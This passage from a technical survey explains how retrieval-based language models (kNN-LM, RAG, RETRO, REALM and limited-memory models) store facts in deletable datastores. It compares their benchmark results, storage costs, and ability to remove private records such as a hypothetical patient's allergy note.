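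They also tested whether a model that had memorized the text could replace the datastore. They trained a second model until it could reproduce its training text perfectly, then mixed its predictions with the original model's. This improved perplexity on the validation text by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. They concluded that memorizing everything in the weights makes a model's embeddings less useful for new text, whereas a datastore can hold the examples without changing the embeddings. This is encouraging for removable knowledge because it suggests that the weights need only learn which contexts are similar.

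### SILO's results with a datastore

SILO is the main test of the method on text that a developer deliberately kept out of training. Min and colleagues trained their middle model on public-domain and software-licensed text, then tested it on eight kinds of text that were mostly unlike its training data, with a separate datastore for each. The largest datastore held about a billion records, each with a key of 2,048 numbers.

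The SILO paper compared the kNN-LM with a simpler method that finds the most similar passage and puts it in the model's prompt. The last column below shows how much of the perplexity gap between SILO and Pythia the kNN-LM closed. Figures above 100% mean that SILO with the kNN-LM had lower perplexity than Pythia, which had no datastore.

| Test text | SILO alone | With kNN-LM | With passage in prompt | Pythia | Gap closed by kNN-LM |
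|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 | 52% |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
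| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 | 91% |

The kNN-LM closed 91% of the average gap, and putting the passage in the prompt closed 27%. But the 91% relies on large gains in some areas to offset shortfalls in others. With each result capped at 100%, the eight figures average 76%. The datastore was most useful for clinical notes, news and emails, and least useful for books.

The best settings varied in the same way. In Min and colleagues' formula, λ weights the model, but the values they list appear to be weights on the datastore, as in the formula above. They chose 0.7 for news and clinical notes and 0.2 for books, where the neighbors were less helpful.

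Perplexity on Wikipedia validation text fell steadily as the datastore grew, from 16.8 with 51 million records to 15.7 with 205 million and 14.2 with about a billion, or roughly 0.6 for each doubling. Min and colleagues call this trend log-linear and suggest that larger datastores could close the remaining gaps. If the trend continued, matching Pythia's 9.0 would take about 400 billion records. The copy of English Wikipedia that Khandelwal and colleagues used has only about three billion tokens, so most of those records would have to come from text less similar to Wikipedia.

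The datastore also raised SILO's average accuracy on the ten classification tests from 57.0% to 71.1%, just above Pythia's 70.8%. But Min and colleagues also let the kNN-LM count related words as answers, so words similar to "great" could count toward judging a review positive. They don't describe giving this help to the models without a datastore, so some of the improvement may come from the scoring. Results also varied by task, and on one set of film reviews SILO with a datastore scored 67.9% to Pythia's 80.4%.

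Min and colleagues replaced SILO's parts one at a time to find the source of the remaining gap. A kNN-LM uses a model to make its own predictions and to encode text for the search, and a different model can do each job. Using Pythia for the predictions improved perplexity much more than using it for the encoding. SILO's encodings therefore matched similar contexts quite well in unfamiliar kinds of text, even when its next-word predictions were poor.

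This also helps explain why the kNN-LM did better than putting a passage in the prompt. A retrieved passage helps only if the model can use it to predict unfamiliar text, whereas a kNN-LM takes the next word directly from its records. So a developer restricted to permissive text can still train a useful encoder, but may need more varied training text to improve the model's own predictions.

### Limits of the comparison

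Min and colleagues built each datastore from the training portion of the same source as the test text. For instance, the test emails and the emails in the datastore came from the same company. A real assistant receives questions on many subjects and has to search a mixed datastore or choose the right datastore for each question.

Choosing the wrong datastore can make predictions worse. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 separately with a datastore of mostly news and Wikipedia text and one of mathematics textbooks. On Wikipedia text, the first lowered perplexity from 10.63 to 9.74, while the textbooks raised it to 11.33. Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better answers, since even matching datastores generally failed to help on reasoning tasks.

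One remedy is to adjust λ for each token. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the datastore more weight when its nearest record was a close match, which lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50. The same rule could reduce the harm from an unsuitable datastore, but they tested it only with suitable ones.

Repeated text is another concern, because Min and colleagues don't describe checking the datastores for overlap with the test text. In one news example, the test article and the retrieved article quote the same podcast remark. In an email example, the system used a similar forwarding header in another message to complete an employee's surname.

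Drozdov and colleagues measured how much such repetition matters by removing from the datastore every stretch of text that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text. This reduced the datastore's benefit from 2.53 points of perplexity to 0.60 on WikiText-103, but only from 7.02 to 5.98 on a collection of older books. Repetition therefore explains most of the gain on WikiText-103 but little of the gain on the books. Min and colleagues' results may likewise depend on repetition more for news and emails than for books.

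Whether this is a flaw depends on what the datastore is for. If a doctor asks about Berg's allergy, the company wants the system to find the note and repeat it. The same ability could let an unauthorized user extract private records. Success at finding repeated text is weaker evidence that a datastore can replace the broader skills a model gains from training on news or books.

The comparison with Pythia also favors SILO because only SILO had a datastore. Min and colleagues found that a datastore improves Pythia too, and that Pythia with one outperforms SILO with one. The 91% shows how far SILO caught up with a model of similar size without a datastore. It doesn't measure how much performance a developer loses by keeping restricted text out of training, because a developer willing to train on that text could add a datastore as well.

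### Storage and speed

A kNN-LM needs a lot of storage because it keeps an embedding for every token. At two bytes per number, a key of 2,048 numbers takes 4,096 bytes, so a billion keys take about 4.1 terabytes. The text itself takes far less space. Geng and colleagues' larger datastore covers 610 million tokens, which take 2.2 gigabytes as text.

Larger models tend to have longer embeddings, so their datastores take up more space. Han and colleagues used a model with seven billion weights, and each key in their datastore had 4,096 numbers. They needed 570 gibibytes (about 612 gigabytes) for one sixty-fourth of English Wikipedia. The whole encyclopedia would take about 39 terabytes at that rate.

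Operators therefore compress the keys, usually with product quantization. The software cuts each key into pieces, for example 64 pieces of 32 numbers each. For each piece, it learns 256 typical patterns from a sample of keys, then stores only the number of the closest pattern. That number, from 0 to 255, fits in one byte, so the key shrinks from 4,096 bytes to 64. An eight-byte identifier brings each record to 72 bytes, so a billion records take about 72 gigabytes. Geng and colleagues' 610 million records took 44 gigabytes, also about 72 bytes each.

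Compression makes the distances approximate, but performance drops only modestly. In a test with 51 million Wikipedia records, Min and colleagues replaced the original keys with compressed ones. Perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.8, still well below the model's 19.7 without the datastore.

The index also sorts the keys into clusters. Khandelwal and colleagues used 4,096 clusters and searched the 32 nearest to each query. The software learns the cluster centers and the compression patterns from a sample of the keys, so a deleted record may have slightly influenced both.

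Even with these shortcuts, searching at every token is slow. On Min and colleagues' hardware, SILO processed 1,829 tokens per second without a datastore and 27 with a datastore of a billion records. It processed 420 when a passage was put in the prompt instead, partly because the Wikipedia datastore then needed only 2.3 million passages. The researchers warn that their machine's slow disk exaggerated the differences. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) measured slowdowns of roughly 10 to 30 times on other equipment.

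Many of these searches are unnecessary. Junxian He and colleagues found that the probability the datastore gave the correct token matched or exceeded the model's only 39% of the time. They trained a small network to predict when a search would help, and used it to skip half of the searches. This nearly doubled the speed, from 277 to 530 tokens per second, and left perplexity almost unchanged.

### Moving the datastore back into the weights

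Because of these drawbacks, some recent work uses the datastore only during training. *Memory Decoder* (2025) and *MLP Memory* (2025) train a separate network to imitate the datastore's predictions. The operator then mixes that network's output with the language model's and no longer needs to search the datastore. Researchers still study models that search a live datastore, sometimes on a small scale. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026), for instance, uses models with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights to study grammar.

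Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, took the imitation approach furthest. They built a datastore of 207 billion records and used it to train memory networks with up to 6.9 billion weights. Adding the largest network to a Pythia model with 410 million weights raised its average score on 17 tests from 29.9 to 37.3, about the same as that of a Pythia model with 12 billion weights.

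These networks are faster and smaller than a datastore. But like learned memory layers, they consist of weights, so deleting Berg's records wouldn't remove what a network had already learned from them. The training method may also strengthen memorization. When Wei and colleagues gave a biology memory network the first eight tokens of answers from its training data, it reproduced the next 16 exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model of the same size given ordinary further training on the same data.

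## Models that read retrieved passages

A kNN-LM takes only one token from each record it finds. Other systems let the model read whole passages, so it can combine a fact in the datastore with information stored in its weights. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), puts the passages in the model's prompt. RETRO, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, reads them through extra layers trained for that purpose.

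### Passages in the prompt

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's AI assistant which drug Anna Berg is allergic to. The software has already split every document into passages, often about 100 words long. It finds the passages that best match the question, copies them into the prompt before the question and runs the model. The model can then find the answer in Berg's note, as it could if the doctor had pasted it in.

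The search can compare either words or embeddings. The standard word-matching method, BM25, gives a passage a score for each query word it contains. Rare words count for more, so "Berg" would count for far more than "which". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages get no advantage for their length. An embedding search can also find passages that use different words from the query, such as "reacts badly to antibiotics" for a question about drug allergies.

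Whether embeddings or BM25 work better depends on the task. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) found that their system correctly answered 44.0% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with embeddings and 31.8% with BM25. BM25 was slightly better for checking factual claims (75.1% to 74.5%), perhaps because the claims usually named the people and things involved. In *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) found that BM25 was better than three embedding methods for predicting the next words of a document.

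Lewis and colleagues gave RAG its name. In their system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is roughly

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where z runs over the best few passages, p(z | x) is the weight the search gives a passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability the model gives the answer after reading it. Suppose Berg's note has a weight of 0.8 and a leaflet on antibiotics has 0.2. If the model gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.9 after reading the note and 0.05 after reading the leaflet, the total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. Once the company deletes the note, the leaflet has all the weight and the probability falls to 0.05. But a model that had trained on the note might still give "penicillin" 0.6 after reading only the leaflet, and then the answer would survive the deletion.

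For retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the answering model together with the part of the search that encodes questions. According to *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024), the term now often refers to prompting an existing model without any additional training.

Ram and colleagues tested this simpler form, fetching a new passage every four tokens. Wikipedia passages lowered the perplexity of a 345-million-weight GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text from 26.3 to 21.5. A GPT-2 model about twice the size scored 22.0 without passages. The result is relevant to removable knowledge because GPT-2's developer had excluded Wikipedia pages from the training text.

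Developers can tune a RAG system's retriever, the component that finds passages, even when they leave the language model unchanged. *REPLUG* (2023) treats the model as a black box, runs it once for each retrieved passage and combines the predictions, but allows the retriever to be tuned. Anyone checking what a RAG system learned from restricted text therefore needs to examine both the model and the retriever.

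Lewis and colleagues also tested whether changing the datastore changes the answers. They listed 82 world leadership positions that changed holders between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system who held each one. With a Wikipedia copy from the matching year, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's copy, it named 12% and 4%, respectively.

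This shows that an operator can update a RAG system's answers without retraining, but it is weaker evidence about deletion. Each copy of Wikipedia supplied a different answer that could override whatever was stored in the model's weights, whereas deleting Berg's note supplies no replacement. When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, which is closer to deletion, the same system still answered 11.8% of Natural Questions items correctly.

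### How RETRO reads a chunk

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens, but this example uses chunks of four words for simplicity. Suppose one record in the datastore contains the chunk "Our patient Anna Berg" and its continuation, "is allergic to penicillin". A doctor has typed "The patient Anna Berg", and the model is about to write the next four words.

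1. The system embeds the doctor's four words with BERT, an older language model whose weights stay fixed, and searches for stored chunks with similar embeddings.
2. It fetches the two nearest records, including their continuations.
3. A small network called an encoder turns every token in those records into a list of numbers. The encoder also receives the main model's internal state for the doctor's words, so it can represent the same record differently in another context.
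4. As the model writes "should not take penicillin", its cross-attention layers compare each position in the text with the encoded tokens and bring in information from the most relevant ones.
5. The system then searches again, using the four words the model has just written, to help with the next chunk.

Cross-attention resembles the kNN-LM's softmax, but it works inside the model. The layer turns the current position into a query q and each retrieved token j into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, all of them lists of numbers. It then computes

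$$c = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m}}$$

and adds c to the model's internal state. Consider just the eight words of Berg's record when the model has written "should not take". If q · k is 3 for "penicillin", 1 for "allergic" and 0 for the other six words, "penicillin" gets 70% of the attention. This doesn't make "penicillin" 70% likely to come next, because later layers still process the result. An operator therefore can't calculate a record's contribution with simple arithmetic, as with a kNN-LM, and has to run the model again without the record.

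Continuations matter because text that followed a similar chunk is a good guide to what comes next. In a test on web pages, Borgeaud and colleagues got 56% of the benefit of retrieval from continuations alone and 22% from the matching chunks alone.

The system retrieves no passages for the first chunk of a text because it has nothing to search with yet. A question may be much shorter than a 64-token chunk, so for question answering the researchers padded each question to make the answer start at a chunk boundary.

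### RETRO's datastore and results

RETRO retrieved from 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during testing, and the latter is more than 500 times the size of the first kNN-LM's largest datastore. Storing one key per chunk made this scale possible. For a four-billion-token copy of Wikipedia, Borgeaud and colleagues needed 215 gigabytes for RETRO's index and 15 terabytes for a kNN-LM's keys.

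The largest RETRO model had 7.5 billion weights. It did better than two much larger dense models, Jurassic-1 (178 billion weights) and Gopher (280 billion), on most of the Pile's subject areas. It gained nothing on mathematics problems or technical chat logs, possibly because the search found no useful chunks. After fine-tuning, RETRO answered 45.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for a dense model of about the same size. Fusion-in-Decoder, a contemporary system that also read retrieved passages, reached 51.4%. The researchers suspected that RETRO relied too little on what it retrieved.

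Copies of test text in a datastore can easily distort perplexity comparisons. On WikiText-103, a RETRO model's perplexity fell from 18.97 with a datastore of Wikipedia text to 3.92 with the full datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the test articles from their Wikipedia data, along with any document that closely matched a test document. They attribute part of the improvement to partial copies that this filter missed.

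### How much of the gain comes from copying

To measure the effect of copies, Borgeaud and colleagues took each 64-token chunk of test text, found its ten nearest chunks in the training data, and measured the longest run of tokens it shared with any of them. They then scored the models only on chunks whose overlap was below a chosen limit. RETRO still beat the dense model on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their neighbors. They concluded that RETRO could both copy retrieved text and draw general knowledge from it.

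Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, questioned this conclusion because even if a chunk shares only seven tokens with its neighbor, those seven could account for nearly all the improvement. They built a smaller RETRO and sorted individual tokens by overlap, the number of consecutive tokens ending at that token that also appeared together in a retrieved chunk. If the test text and the neighbor both contain "allergic to penicillin" but differ before that, "penicillin" has an overlap of three.

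Retrieval reduced a RETRO model's loss by 11% overall, from 3% on Wikipedia to 42% on code. Almost all of the reduction came from tokens that overlapped with the retrieved text. At an overlap of five, the loss was only 6% of the loss for tokens with no overlap, and retrieval made predictions for non-overlapping tokens slightly worse on balance. The datastore was about 2.5% the size of the original RETRO's, and the comparison model had also been trained with retrieval, so a larger RETRO might benefit more from text it doesn't copy.

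If copying drives the gains, searching for shared words (as BM25 does) should help more than searching for similar meanings (as embedding search does). Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested this by changing only the search method of an already trained RETRO. Its perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with embedding search and 8.95 with BM25.

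The evidence for copying is strong, but "overlap" covers more than reproducing long passages. Any answer taken word for word from a passage counts, even if the model had to understand the passage to find it. For example, a model that reads "Berg must avoid penicillin" and completes "Berg is allergic to" with "penicillin" produces an overlapping token. Copying makes deletion easier, because a passage that mostly supplies its own words has little effect once it is removed. As with the kNN-LM, though, gains from copying are weak evidence that a datastore can replace broader training.

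### Why deleting a chunk doesn't undo training

RETRO wasn't designed for removal. Borgeaud and colleagues drew its training text and its datastore from the same collection of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code. During training, they only prevented the model from retrieving chunks of the document it was learning to predict. If Berg's note had been in that collection, the model could have trained on the note and retrieved it. Deleting the note's chunks from the datastore afterward would stop the model from retrieving the note but wouldn't change the weights.

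RETRO's weights probably absorbed a lot from its training data, since with retrieval switched off it performed nearly as well as a dense model of similar size trained on the same data. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann, 2025) cites work suggesting that models trained with retrieval learn somewhat less about the world and more about grammar. Even if they do learn less about the world, that doesn't guarantee that their weights hold none of the information someone wants deleted.

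A model that benefits from retrieving a text may still have that text in its weights. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a datastore of text the model had already trained on provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of a datastore of held-out text.

To make RETRO's knowledge revocable, a developer would have to keep restricted text out of both the training text and the datastore used during training. The datastore matters because a model that retrieves Berg's note while learning to predict another document adjusts its weights partly in response to the note. The developer should train with a datastore of permissive text and connect the restricted one only after training.

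To build such a system with less training, Borgeaud and colleagues froze the weights of a finished dense model and trained only the added encoder and cross-attention layers, which made up less than 10% of the weights in their largest model. This took 3% of the original number of training sequences and worked almost as well as training RETRO from scratch. With retrieval off, the model behaves exactly like the original. A developer could start with a model trained on openly licensed text, such as Comma, and train the added layers on more of the same kind of text.

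However, the new layers need training examples that closely match the retrieved text. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann added the layers to a model with 345 million weights and limited how many tokens each 64-token chunk could share with its neighbors. With limits up to about 32 tokens, the model barely learned to use retrieval. Above that, perplexity fell sharply. A small permissive corpus with its duplicates removed may contain too few close matches. The researchers found that adding paraphrases of the training chunks to the retrieved text cut the training needed by about 40%. But they generated the paraphrases with Llama 3, so a company worried about restricted text would have to consider what Llama 3 was trained on.

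### Retrievers that train with the reader

The retriever also has weights, and it can learn from restricted text too. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a retriever and the model that reads its passages together. Their system hides words in a sentence, retrieves passages and predicts the hidden words. Training changes each passage's relevance score in proportion to

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

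so passages that help more than average move up. In the earlier example, the average probability of "penicillin" was 0.73. Berg's note gets (0.9/0.73 − 1) × 0.8 = +0.19, and the leaflet gets (0.05/0.73 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.19. The retriever learns to connect questions about Berg with her note, and that connection is stored in its weights.

Deleting the note wouldn't reverse this training. The retriever might still place Berg's name close to text about penicillin allergies, and retrieve the hospital's general advice on those allergies when someone asks about her. Someone who noticed the pattern could guess her allergy. RETRO avoids this problem by keeping its retriever fixed, but the developer would still need to check what data the retriever was originally trained on.

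Joint training also takes a lot of computation, because every change to the retriever makes the stored embeddings out of date. Guu and colleagues rebuilt their index of 13 million passages about every 500 training steps. When they rebuilt it one-thirtieth as often, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

A developer could avoid restricted text by training both parts on permissive text only. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence in *Atlas* about how much this might hurt performance. They trained one version of their system on Wikipedia and another on general web pages, each with a datastore from the same source. They then gave each version a Wikipedia datastore and a small number of examples from three tasks, including question answering and fact checking.

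| Training text and datastore | Average score, 64 examples | Average score, 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 42.4 | 50.6 |
| Web pages, then switched to Wikipedia | 41.1 | 49.4 |

Switching to an unfamiliar datastore lowered the score by little more than a point. Keeping the retriever fixed while training the rest of the system on the tasks lowered scores more, from an average of 51.7 to 48.3 with 1,024 examples. This suggests that the developer should tune the retriever, but on examples that contain no restricted text.

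Neither system was a test of removal, because both were built on language models that had already learned a great deal from general text. Izacard and colleagues started from T5, and Guu and colleagues started from BERT. The web pages used to train Atlas may also have repeated facts from Wikipedia.

### Comparing the three methods

The table uses a 300-token clinical note as its example and RAG in its current form, with an unchanged model.

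| | kNN-LM | RAG | RETRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a record is | One token, with an embedding of the text before it | A passage, often about 100 words | A 64-token chunk and the 64 tokens after it |
| How it reaches the output | The system mixes the record's token into the model's prediction | The model reads the passage in its prompt | Cross-attention layers read the encoded chunk |
| What needs training | Nothing | Nothing, unless the developer tunes the retriever | The encoder and cross-attention layers |
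| Records to delete for the note | About 300 | Two or three | Five |

None of the three requires retraining after a deletion, provided the model and retriever never learned from the note.

Deleting part of a document takes more care. In RETRO, each chunk in the middle of a document appears in two records, first as the continuation of the previous chunk and then at the start of its own record. If the company deletes only the record that begins with Berg's allergy, the previous record can still supply the same words. With RAG, the company would edit the passage and compute a new embedding for it. Both methods can embed each passage separately, which avoids the kNN-LM's problem of keys that carry traces of an earlier patient's note.

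The methods also differ when the company replaces its language model. A kNN-LM's keys come from the model, so the company must rebuild the whole datastore. RETRO can keep its datastore but needs new reading layers. RAG needs neither, and Ram and colleagues argue that the need for special architectures and retraining held back systems like RETRO. In the SILO experiments, however, putting a passage in the prompt, as RAG does, helped much less than a kNN-LM when the model had trained on little similar text.

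## Training a model to look facts up instead of memorizing them

Ordinary training rewards a model for memorizing facts, even when the model has a datastore to find them in. To train a limited memory language model (LMLM), the developer marks the facts in the training text, copies them into a datastore and doesn't train the model to predict them, so the model learns to look them up instead.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues introduced the approach in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), using a datastore of short, structured facts. The published version (2026) replaces "Large" with "Limited" in the title. The successor, Co-LMLM, stores free-form text and searches it with the model's internal state.

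### One sentence, step by step

In the first design, a separate model called an annotator takes a sentence such as "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" and expresses the fact as a triple: an entity (Napoleon), a relation (Birth Date) and a value (August 15, 1769). The software copies the triple into the datastore and also inserts it into the sentence as a simulated lookup, so the training text contains the date twice.

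| Part of the training text | Source | Does the model train to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Original sentence | Yes |
| A marker that opens the lookup | Annotator | Yes |
| "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" | Annotator | Yes |
| A marker that requests the value | Annotator | Yes |
| "August 15, 1769" | Returned value | No |
| A marker that closes the lookup | Annotator | No |
| "August 15, 1769." | Original sentence | Yes |

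The training loss is the usual one with a mask added:

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t};\, \theta)$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. Suppose the model gives a token in the returned date a probability of 0.001. Ordinarily this token would add 6.91 to the loss, and training would raise its probability. With the mask it adds nothing, so learning to predict the returned date would not lower the loss.

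The model is still trained to predict the date in the original sentence. But that date comes right after the returned copy, so the model can predict it by copying, which works for any date.

When someone later asks about Napoleon's birthday, the model writes "Napoleon was born on", opens a lookup and writes the entity and relation. The software turns this request into an embedding and finds the triple whose embedding is most similar. If the cosine similarity between the two is at least 0.6 (it is 1 when embeddings point in the same direction), the software inserts the triple's stored value. Otherwise it inserts "unknown". The model then continues the sentence.

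Matching by similarity tolerates small differences in wording, but it can return the wrong fact. In one sample biography, the model requested the year that the footballer Ko Itakura joined his club. The datastore returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", but the model still gave the year as "2013". Zhao and colleagues also tried requiring requests to match a datastore entry exactly, but this made their largest model's biographies less accurate.

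### Marking the facts automatically

To mark the facts in three billion tokens of Wikipedia automatically, Zhao and colleagues first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, annotate a seed set of about a thousand documents. GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so some of its lookups depended on information that appeared later in the text, which a model writing from left to right wouldn't have. To filter these out, they briefly trained a second model on the annotations and discarded the 10% of lookups with the highest loss. They then trained an annotator with eight billion weights on the remaining examples and ran it over the full corpus.

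The resulting datastore held 54.6 million triples and 8.5 million different relation labels, or about one label for every six triples, even though the researchers had asked for reusable labels. The same fact can therefore appear under several labels. To erase Anna Berg's allergy, the hospital's company might have to find records labeled "Allergy", "Drug Reaction" and "Medication to Avoid". If it missed one, the model might still reveal the allergy. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) traced most answers that survived deletion to similar records still in the datastore.

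Zhao and colleagues also tested whether some facts are better left in the weights. They ranked facts by how much a lookup reduced the loss, then trained models with different shares of the facts moved into the datastore, starting with those that benefited most. As the share rose, perplexity and factual accuracy kept improving, and language understanding stayed about the same. They found no reason to keep any facts in the weights, at least among those that fit into triples.

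### Searching with the model's internal state

Many facts don't fit neatly into triples, and the model has to predict how the annotator labeled each fact. Artzi (2026), who helped develop the first design, called it "brittle" in *Updates* and said it had serious problems with scaling and with the range of facts it could express. Co-LMLM, by Feldman and colleagues, drops the entity and relation labels. Each record holds a short span of text copied from a document. The record's key is the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at a particular position.

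With the Napoleon sentence, Co-LMLM works like this:

1. The model writes "Napoleon was born on" and then a marker that opens a lookup.
2. The software takes the hidden state at that marker and finds the record with the most similar key.
3. It inserts the record's text, such as "15 August 1769", followed by a closing marker.
4. The model continues, stating the date in its own words.

If no key has a similarity of at least 0.7, the software inserts nothing and the model answers from its weights. This helps with facts that were never in the datastore, but it is a problem for deleted ones. If the company deleted Berg's allergy record, the model would guess, whereas the first design would at least insert "unknown".

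The model has to learn hidden states that work as search queries. During training, each marked span therefore comes with a question that it answers, in this case "When was Napoleon born?" The model also processes the question, which ends with a marker of its own. Let $f_i$ be the hidden state where lookup i opens and $q_i$ the hidden state at the end of its question, both scaled to length one. A contrastive loss rewards the model for making each lookup more similar to its own question than to the other questions in the same batch of training text:

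$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{f_i \cdot q_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{f_i \cdot q_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose a batch has two questions, and a lookup has a similarity of 0.8 to the right one and 0.6 to the wrong one. The right question gets 95% of the weight, giving a loss of 0.06. With a temperature of 1, it would get only 55%, giving a loss of 0.60.

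Feldman and colleagues also compute the loss in the other direction, comparing each question with all the lookups, and average the two to get $L_{\text{con}}$. They train the model on both goals at once:

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + 0.25\, L_{\text{con}}$$

The first term is the masked loss from before, where the mask now covers the inserted span and the closing marker.

After training, the developer runs the model over the annotated text again and stores the hidden state at each lookup as a key. The model computes this state before it reads the span, so the key for "penicillin" doesn't directly encode that word. But as with a kNN-LM, keys contain some information from earlier text, so the key for a later prescription in Berg's note may still reflect her allergy after the company deletes the allergy record.

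Feldman and colleagues tested whether hidden states made better queries than words by training a variant that writes out a question before each lookup. It answered 7.5% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, compared with 21.7% for Co-LMLM, and took about 29 milliseconds to form each query, compared with about 2. The variant's one advantage was that a person could read what it was searching for, whereas with Co-LMLM a person can read only what the search returned.

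### Co-LMLM's annotators

Co-LMLM needs more annotation than the first design because every fact must have a question. Feldman and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate 60,000 documents in short chunks, because quality fell on longer texts. They told it to mark details that someone might type into a search engine, such as names, dates and numbers, but to leave common knowledge unmarked, such as Paris being the capital of France. A question couldn't use information from later in the document, since that might teach the model being trained a fact it was supposed to look up.

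They then trained two smaller models on these examples. One labels each token as the beginning of a fact, inside a fact or outside any fact, so a marked span always matches the document word for word. The other writes the question and a reworded answer. The rewording gives the model learning to look facts up practice with retrieved text that doesn't exactly match the sentence it is writing.

To measure annotation quality, the researchers used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to check passages from 25 Wikipedia articles and then reviewed several themselves. The annotators had found 704 of 723 facts, or 97%, but only 76% of their 790 annotations had a suitable span, question and answer. The most common mistake was marking something that wasn't a fact, which might teach the model to make needless lookups.

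The missed facts are a bigger problem for removal, because the model trains to predict them like any other text. Co-LMLM's Wikipedia datastore has about 240 million records. If the annotators missed 3% of facts throughout the corpus, several million facts remained in the ordinary training text.

### Results against matched models

The fairest comparison is between models of the same size that trained on the same articles. Feldman and colleagues trained three models on Wikipedia, each with about 360 million weights: a standard model, an improved version of the first LMLM, and a Co-LMLM. The two LMLMs could use their datastores during the tests. All scores are percentages.

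| Test | Standard | First LMLM | Co-LMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: hard questions with short answers | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 |
| PopQA: questions about obscure subjects | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| TriviaQA: general trivia | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 |
| FactScore: share of correct claims in biographies | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 |
| T-REx: completing a factual sentence | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Average of five language-understanding tests | 41.8 | 42.1 | 40.6 |

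Co-LMLM made large gains on every factual test except T-REx, where the difference was within the margin of error. Its language-understanding score was slightly lower than the standard model's, but random guessing would score 30.7, so a loss is hard to detect in models this small. When the models were trained on 90 billion tokens of web pages from FineWeb-Edu, their language-understanding scores were almost identical, at 55.1 for Co-LMLM and 55.0 for the standard model.

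Perplexity on articles from Simple English Wikipedia also improved, from 14.0 for the standard model to 10.5 for Co-LMLM. The researchers chose these articles because the datastore probably held most of their facts in different words. Co-LMLM's figure is somewhat optimistic because it ignores how likely the model was to start each lookup in the right place, but its perplexity was still lower when the researchers included that.

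The Co-LMLM trained on web pages scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from 2025. But SimpleQA's designers meant it to measure the facts stored in a model's weights. Co-LMLM had a datastore built from Wikipedia, so its score shows that a small model can use a datastore well, not that its weights store more facts than a large model's.

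Results for the first LMLM were similar. Zhao and colleagues reported a FactScore of 31.9 for their largest model, with 382 million weights, compared with 14.0 for a standard model of the same size and 34.0 for Llama 2 with seven billion weights. The LMLM's perplexity was 6.3, lower than the standard model's 7.7. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the researchers made lookups more likely when the model wrote biographies and forced a lookup for every T-REx question.

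### Comparison with passages in the prompt

RAG is a simpler way to give a small model access to facts. Zhao and colleagues compared an LMLM with 355 million weights to a GPT-2 model of the same size that used RAG, with four Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The LMLM scored higher on FactScore (23.9 to 20.1) and PopQA (52.0 to 37.5). RAG scored higher on T-REx (75.8 to 58.7), probably because that test uses sentences taken directly from Wikipedia, so a search could often find the exact sentence.

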